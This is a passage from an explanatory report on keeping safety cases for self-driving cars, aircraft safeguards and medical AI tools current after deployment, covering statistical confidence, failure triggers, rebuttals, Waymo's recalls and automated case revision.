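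If the log also records the type of failure (a needless intervention or a missed danger) and the analysis takes this into account, restoring confidence takes about 10 trillion decisions, or roughly three years of continuous driving by the same fleet. It takes this long because the sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor would almost never make that mistake, which makes the failure stronger evidence of a bad monitor. With a slightly weaker prior assumption, no amount of later success is enough. These are worst cases, not predictions, but they show that a calculation with a conservative prior can still be too optimistic if the log omits the type of failure. A deployer should therefore record the type of every failure from the first day.

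These results apply only while the software and its surroundings stay broadly the same, unless the assessors can justify a link between the old record and the changed system.

### Failures that come in clusters

In their basic form, all of these formulas treat observations as independent, but they often aren't. Salako and Zhao give several reasons: a car can enter conditions that cause a series of mistakes, one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next, or the surroundings can become steadily more demanding.

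If the four taxiing failures all happened on one wet evening on the same worn runway, the airline may have evidence of one bad evening, not four separate events. Counting them as a single failure gives Beta(24, 9), with a mean of 72.7% instead of 66.7%. The problem is even clearer with video, where ten consecutive frames may show the same hidden cone. Herd and Heinemann assume that their windows are independent and leave this problem for later work.

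Successes can cluster too. Salako and Muhammad calculated worst-case confidence for an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As the system operates without failure, this confidence first rises, then eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean record could mean that the system is excellent or that it has been in one long spell of easy conditions, and the sceptical assessor comes to favour the second explanation. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a record with some failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. This is plausibly because scattered failures are evidence that outcomes don't come in long runs.

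An airline's 100,000 operations at one dry airport provide much weaker evidence than the same number across many airports and seasons. Engineers can record the place, date and conditions of each operation, group related failures into episodes, and check whether their conclusion still holds when each episode is counted once.

### Where the thresholds come from

Denney and Pai set their indicator for the safeguard at no more than two failures in ten operations. They added one standard deviation to the prior mean of 75%, which gave 82.5%, and required performance at least that good. Two failures in ten is a success rate of 80%, slightly below 82.5%.

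More importantly, the threshold would cause frequent false alarms. If the aircraft needed the safeguard in all ten operations, a safeguard that was still 75% reliable would violate the indicator 47% of the time. With 100 demands and an alarm at 33 failures, false alarms would occur less than 5% of the time, and the airline would have about a 94% chance of noticing a drop in reliability to 60%.

The cone monitor has a different problem because its violation rate depends on how many cones each frame shows. Suppose the software misses each cone with a probability of 4.3%, independently of the others. It will violate the indicator in 4.3% of frames that show one cone, but in only about one in 30,000 frames that show ten. A rise in violations might therefore mean only that the car has passed more isolated cones. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning.

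Engineers can make a threshold less arbitrary by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the airline and its regulator agree that overrun risk may rise by no more than half. If nothing else changes, Denney and Pai's figures imply that the safeguard's failure rate can rise from 25% to about 38%. The limit of one half is still a choice, but managers and regulators can debate a limit on risk more easily than a standard deviation.

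### The dispute over quantified confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) is the most serious criticism of these calculations. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, reviewed 12 techniques and, for nine of them, found examples where the technique gave implausible results. They couldn't build a fair test for the other three.

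In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, an argument claims that engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards of a system, and one technique rates support for the top claim at 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then replace the evidence on one hazard with evidence that the engineers had not eliminated it. Support falls only to 0.77, because the other 20 hazards outweigh it. But if the engineers describe 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, support drops to 0.08, although the system and the evidence are the same. In a test of another technique, Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

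These results matter for monitoring because operating data often contradict only one claim among many, and an average can stay high when one safeguard fails and 20 others work. Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into the calculations, that few techniques specify how much confidence is enough, and that precise numbers can make a weak analysis look rigorous. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence scores to create that impression.

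Their review predates both methods in this section and applies more to Herd and Heinemann's than to Denney and Pai's. It covered techniques that rate an argument, including one that used the same three-part opinions as Subjective Logic. Herd and Heinemann's method is of this kind, and their experiment follows only one claim, so it doesn't show whether a violation would still noticeably affect the top-level claim of a large argument. Denney and Pai estimate the frequency of physical events. Their calculation can also be wrong, but engineers can eventually check it against how often those events happen.

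Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited use of numbers. In their approach, people first look for defeaters and resolve them, then check that each claim follows from those below it. They calculate confidence only for an argument that has passed, so one with an uneliminated hazard would fail before that step. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Subjective Logic a poor fit for assurance arguments, because using it means trying to judge whether an argument is sound and how strong it is at the same time.

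They also acknowledge a problem with their earlier method, which multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim. Twenty claims at 95% each give a combined confidence of 36%, and the figure keeps shrinking as the argument gains levels. They now choose the formula based on how the claims support one another.

This reply deals with the counterexamples only by leaving the hardest judgements to people. It doesn't supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as whether different analysts get similar numbers for the same system, or whether systems with lower scores have more accidents. Until someone produces it, a confidence score is better suited to comparing two versions of an argument, or finding the weakest part of one, than to deciding whether a system may operate.

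Bloomfield and Rushby do offer one simple calculation that deserves wider use. If *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the risk of an overrun is 1.6 in 100,000 if the taxiing argument is correct and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 2.6 in 100,000. The 1% doubt adds more risk than the four safeguard failures did in Denney and Pai's model. For very rare accidents, a more precise estimate from the model helps little if the model may omit a hazard.

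### Evidence that resists numbers

Much of what a deployer learns about operators and governance is qualitative. A hospital might learn from an interview that clinicians open the X-ray tool's result before they look at the image. It can count how often this happens, but no formula converts the count into a chance of harm.

Scoring such evidence can produce nonsense. Graydon and Holloway examined a technique that rates a hazard log partly by asking whether a different person verified it, whether the team's manager is identified, and whether workshop attendance records and information about the staff's competence exist. They imagined two engineers whom everyone knows to be incompetent. Every answer could still be a confident yes, because evidence of a long history of incompetence counts as information about competence, and the log would get a very high rating.

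The alternative is a written review. Herd and colleagues note that safety cases already combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. In the X-ray example, reviewers would treat the interview finding as a possible defeater of the claim that clinicians form their own view. They would either refute it with evidence, perhaps from planted errors, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) regards a case as incomplete until its owners have refuted each potential defeater or justified accepting it. It also recommends ranking defeaters that emerge after deployment, so that staff deal with the most significant first.

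*Defeater Cards* recommends that reviewers record their reasons and assumptions, especially when they dismiss a defeater. If the hospital dismisses the interview finding on the assumption that clinicians open the result early only on quiet evenings, reviewers can see from the record that they need to recheck that assumption when evenings get busier.

Qualitative review can also be unreliable. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument. When a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category on the scale. Experienced reviewers may do better, but a hospital shouldn't assume so. It can have two people write down their judgements separately before discussing them, and include someone who didn't help write the case.

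The reviewers should also see the numbers and the written findings side by side, without a combined score. Clinicians might catch 85% of planted errors at a hospital where nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch the tool off. A combined score would hide that lack of authority, which the hospital needs to fix.

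## Deciding what to do when a condition fails

A trigger obliges somebody to respond, but the right response can range from adding a note to the file to grounding a fleet. In the process Hawkins and Ryan Conmy describe, the owners of the safety case first assess how the new evidence affects it. They then either record a rebuttal, which is a documented reason why the claim still holds, or take action and rewrite the case to match.

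### Following one trigger to its end

This example uses the self-driving fleet from earlier, with the same invented figures. The safety requirement allows 10 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, the software missed 5 in testing, and the trigger is 5.5. Over 100,000 miles, the fleet records 620 misses, or 6.2 per 1,000 miles.

Engineers start by finding every claim that this result could affect. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want them to review at least each branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. Here, that includes the test results, the claim that the tests covered real driving conditions and, higher in the argument, the estimated risk of hitting a pedestrian. If a drifting camera caused the misses, the engineers also have to recheck every other function that uses the camera. They should check whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only part of it.

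Suppose the cars drove 10,000 of those miles at dusk in one city and missed 170 pedestrians there, or 17 per 1,000 miles. Over the other 90,000 miles they missed 450, or 5 per 1,000, the same rate as in testing. The fleet's average rate is well within the requirement, but its rate in that city at dusk is not.

The company can restrict the cars, repair them or withdraw them. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest avoiding a particular environment or lowering the speed limit, and they treat grounding a fleet as an extreme measure. Keeping cars off that city's roads at dusk would bring the rate back to 5 the same day, whereas a repair might take weeks. Grounding every car would end the service even in places where the evidence still supports it.

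The company then adds the interim limit to the top claim of the case. "The fleet is acceptably safe on its approved roads" becomes "the fleet is acceptably safe on its approved roads, except in this city at dusk". The exception is a new condition of safe use, so it needs an owner and a check, such as a daily count of trips that broke it. The company should also write down what evidence would justify lifting the limit.

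Restricting the cars also stops the company from collecting evidence about the fault. Once no car drives there at dusk, the misses stop whether or not the repair works. The company therefore has to test the repair separately, perhaps with trained drivers at the wheel, before it lifts the restriction.

### Telling a rebuttal from an excuse

Unusual weather or help from other sensors can justify a rebuttal. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy add another possible justification, a lack of significant incidents. Any of these reasons could be true, but a manager who wants to keep the cars on the road could also give one without checking it.

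| Response to the trigger | It is a fair rebuttal if | It is an excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| "Other sensors detect these pedestrians" | Records show that they detected nearly all of the 170 in time | Nobody has looked at the 170 cases |
| "The conditions were unusual" | Weather and traffic records show that they are rare enough for the risk to be tolerable | They return every autumn |
| "Nobody has been hurt" | The fleet has driven far enough that a real problem would probably have caused an injury | The fleet would probably have had no injuries either way |
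| "The trigger was too strict" | Engineers can point to a mistake in how they set it | The only objection is that the fleet exceeded it |

The third response is usually the weakest. If the fault caused one injury every two million miles on average, a fleet with the fault would still have a 95% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury.

A rebuttal that relies on another safeguard leaves the system with less backup protection. If the laser sensor now catches what the camera misses, the case depends more heavily on that sensor, and engineers should consider a stricter trigger for it. They can't use the same sensor to excuse a later radar fault without considering the camera and radar faults together.

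It helps to write down acceptable rebuttals when setting the trigger, before anyone has a reason to want one. Each rebuttal should include what would prove it wrong and when somebody will review it. The person who approves it shouldn't be responsible for the service's revenue.

### Who decides, and how fast

| Time available | Who decides | What they can do | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
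| Seconds | The software, or the operator | Slow down, stop, hand over or withhold a result | Why the condition failed |
| Hours or days | The deployer | Restrict use, add staff or switch the system off | Whether other deployers have the same problem |
| Months | The regulator | Investigate, restrict every deployer or withdraw approval | What has changed since the last report |

Each level has to keep the risk acceptable until the next one can decide. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the fastest level in a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation passes a first limit, and if radiation passes a second, it stops and waits for people to retrieve it. In both states it ignores the operator's commands, so nobody can override the response by mistake.

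Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a robot with nobody on board, although somebody may have to fetch it from a place with dangerous radiation. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Designers have to choose the fallback before deployment, because nobody will have time to discuss it when the condition fails.

Regulators can impose a limit on every company at once, but they often do so long after the first warning. In July 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) because its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). California did not bar robotaxis from its freeways until November (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

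In one of the two recalls that followed, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final repair, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Companies can also install a temporary repair, as Waymo did in May in every affected car after finding that, on faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

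### What replaces a withdrawn system

Withdrawing a system makes people safer only if whatever replaces it is safer. Suppose an update to the chest X-ray tool raises its miss rate to 15%, and clinicians still catch 80% of its misses. The tool and clinicians together then miss 3% of cancers, above the hospital's limit of 2%. But if clinicians working without the tool miss 20% of all cancers, withdrawing it would cause more cancers to be missed.

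| Arrangement | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Tool before the update, one clinician | 1% |
| Tool after the update, one clinician | 3% |
| No tool, one clinician | 20% |
| No tool, two clinicians | 4% |
| Tool after the update, two clinicians | 0.6% |

These figures assume that each reader's mistakes are independent, so they probably make the arrangements with more readers look better than they are. Even so, switching off the tool and leaving one clinician would be much worse than keeping the faulty version. The best response is to keep the tool and add a second clinician until the developer fixes it. If the hospital no longer understands how the tool fails, for example because results start to appear on the wrong patients' records, it should switch the tool off, since the 15% figure would then be of little use.

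The hospital's original plan relied on one clinician reading unaided for X-rays from an untested machine. On the table's figures, that clinician would miss far more than 2% of cancers, so those X-rays need a second reader as well.

A second reading of all 10,000 X-rays a year would take about 16 hours a week at five minutes each. A hospital that has cut its staff because the tool saves time may not have those hours, and its clinicians may be out of practice. It should therefore rehearse the fallback. On one day a month, clinicians could read X-rays without seeing the tool's results while a manager records how long they take. The software can still process the images in the background, and clinicians can check any disagreements that evening, so the rehearsal needn't put patients at risk. If the rehearsal goes badly, the hospital has lost its fallback and should correct the safety case before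 it needs one.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side) extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Neither the feature nor the change was unreasonable by itself, but together they meant the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car to clear the road.

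Several organisations noticed the problem separately. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an evaluation after a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. Since the cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred. In Austin, school district police found violations by reviewing video from cameras on the buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers hadn't reported them. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

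| Date | Event | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its evaluation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software update | 38 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating its cars | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars | 79 |
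| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA starts to investigate whether the repair was adequate | 410 |

Waymo's update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. It also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses. The recall required no further work because Waymo had already updated every affected car.

Austin's school district also sought a restriction, asking Waymo more than once to stop operating there on school mornings and afternoons, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations, including some after the update.

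One of those happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, as the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, but the software had stopped the car before a person gave it the wrong answer, and an update to the software's priorities wouldn't have prevented that answer. Waymo needed to check that it had fixed the fault it knew about, and also to monitor the claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses, whatever the cause of a failure.

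NHTSA's new investigation covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents the agency identified in its first evaluation happened after Waymo finished the update, so the update didn't solve the whole problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the count may cover most of the following year. If 40% of the incidents fell in those two months and 60% in nine later school months, the monthly rate would have dropped by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that outsiders can't do this calculation properly because the public version of the filing hides the total.

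Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but violations can go uncited, as Waymo's first known case did.

Waymo's other defence is weaker. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a similar reply to a later violation and reads it as a request to ignore an avoidable danger to children. The crash figure isn't a rebuttal because it supports a different claim from the one that failed.

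Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses would be more relevant if Waymo's safety case claims that its cars do at least as well as people. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. To use the comparison as a rebuttal, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars and human drivers pass a stopped school bus, per bus encountered.

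### Changes agreed in advance

Waymo finished updating its cars 23 days before it filed the recall. In the United States, the maker of a medical device often can't make the change first, because a significant change may need a new application to the FDA. The FDA's review gives it a chance to catch mistakes, but can also delay improvements.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make agreed changes to an authorised device without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The company submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

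The plan for the X-ray tool might let the developer retrain it on images from new models of X-ray machine. It could require the new version to miss no more than 5% of cancers in a private test set, and no more than 8% in any age group. The plan would not cover using the tool to look for a different disease.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate system will pass the test by luck. If a version that is slightly too weak has a 20% chance of passing, a developer who tries five such versions on fresh samples has a 67% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger results after each failure.

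A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so repairing an unexpected fault may still require a new application. It also doesn't include an assessment of any particular hospital, so the hospital should still treat each new version as a trigger and run its own reference test, even if the FDA agreed to the change two years earlier.

### Letting software revise the case

People can overlook affected claims when they trace a trigger by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found the upkeep of safety cases to be largely manual, costly and error-prone. It also found that existing methods of tracing a change tend to overestimate how much of the case it affects. Several projects try to automate parts of this work.

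*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which turns each piece of evidence into a machine-readable record of the property measured, the result and the exact version tested. Software combines these records into a safety case and blocks the release of any version that breaks a rule. Monitoring adds new records after release. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from a set of documents, and the share of its answers with factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The software alerts an engineer because the rate is above the 3% limit, and automatically reinstalls the previous version because the rate is also above 4%.

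That response might not help. Zhao suggests that errors probably rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version would get the same questions, and nothing in the example suggests that it would answer them better. The 5% error rate also comes from a sample of 1,000 answers, so the true rate could be from about 3.8% to 6.5%, and may be below the 4% limit. An engineer who read some of the wrong answers might have added the missing documents instead. For judgements that are hard to measure, Zhao suggests that the release rules could also require a signed review by an expert.

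Abeywickrama and colleagues' Continuous Assurance Framework automates the argument diagram. Engineers list properties the nuclear robot must have, such as always stopping at critical radiation levels. Whenever they save a change to the list, the software checks the properties against a mathematical model of the robot and redraws the diagram with the results. This avoids copying errors and outdated diagrams. But the results describe only the model, so if the real robot's radiation sensor read too low, the model would still pass every check and the diagram would look just as convincing.

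They have built only this design-stage part. In their plan for later stages, monitors would reopen a claim when an assumption failed, and software would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. People would still handle the claims with the highest stakes.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* uses existing safety standards for robots that work alongside people to decide what the case should contain and which indicators to monitor. It considers safeguards such as limits on force and speed, and proposes adding a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real robot. These robots are a promising place to start because sensors can measure force and speed directly, while the safety of a chatbot's advice is much harder to measure.

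*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists obstacles to using such methods on a large scale. The first is too much evidence. If a company checks 40 conditions every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, somebody will have to assess about 146 false alarms a year. The second is the computing work needed to revise the argument whenever the AI's behaviour changes. The third is a lack of common standards and dependable tools, without which a regulator may struggle to compare or check the results.

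Lee and colleagues also provide a template for arguing that a system is still safe after an update. The company shows that it followed its change procedure, that its indicators stayed within preset limits, and that testing found no statistically significant worsening from the old version to the new one. The last requirement is too easy to meet with a small test. If a hospital tried each version on a different set of 200 cancers, it would detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 7.5% only about 27% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues use a better standard, which requires evidence that any worsening is smaller than an agreed amount.

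Language models could draft the revisions. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which models quickly produced the structure of a safety case, but human reviewers had to make it accurate and trace its evidence. Some of those studies used GPT-4, so newer models may well do better. Someone would still have to find out whether the evidence is true, for instance by asking the night staff whether they check the tool's results.

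Software is best suited to steps that increase caution, such as reopening a claim, blocking a release or applying a restriction with a tested fallback. A person should approve every rebuttal and every decision to lift a limit, because a mistake in either can put an unsafe system back into use. In the self-driving example, software could stop dusk trips within minutes, but an engineer would have to review the repair before the trips resumed.
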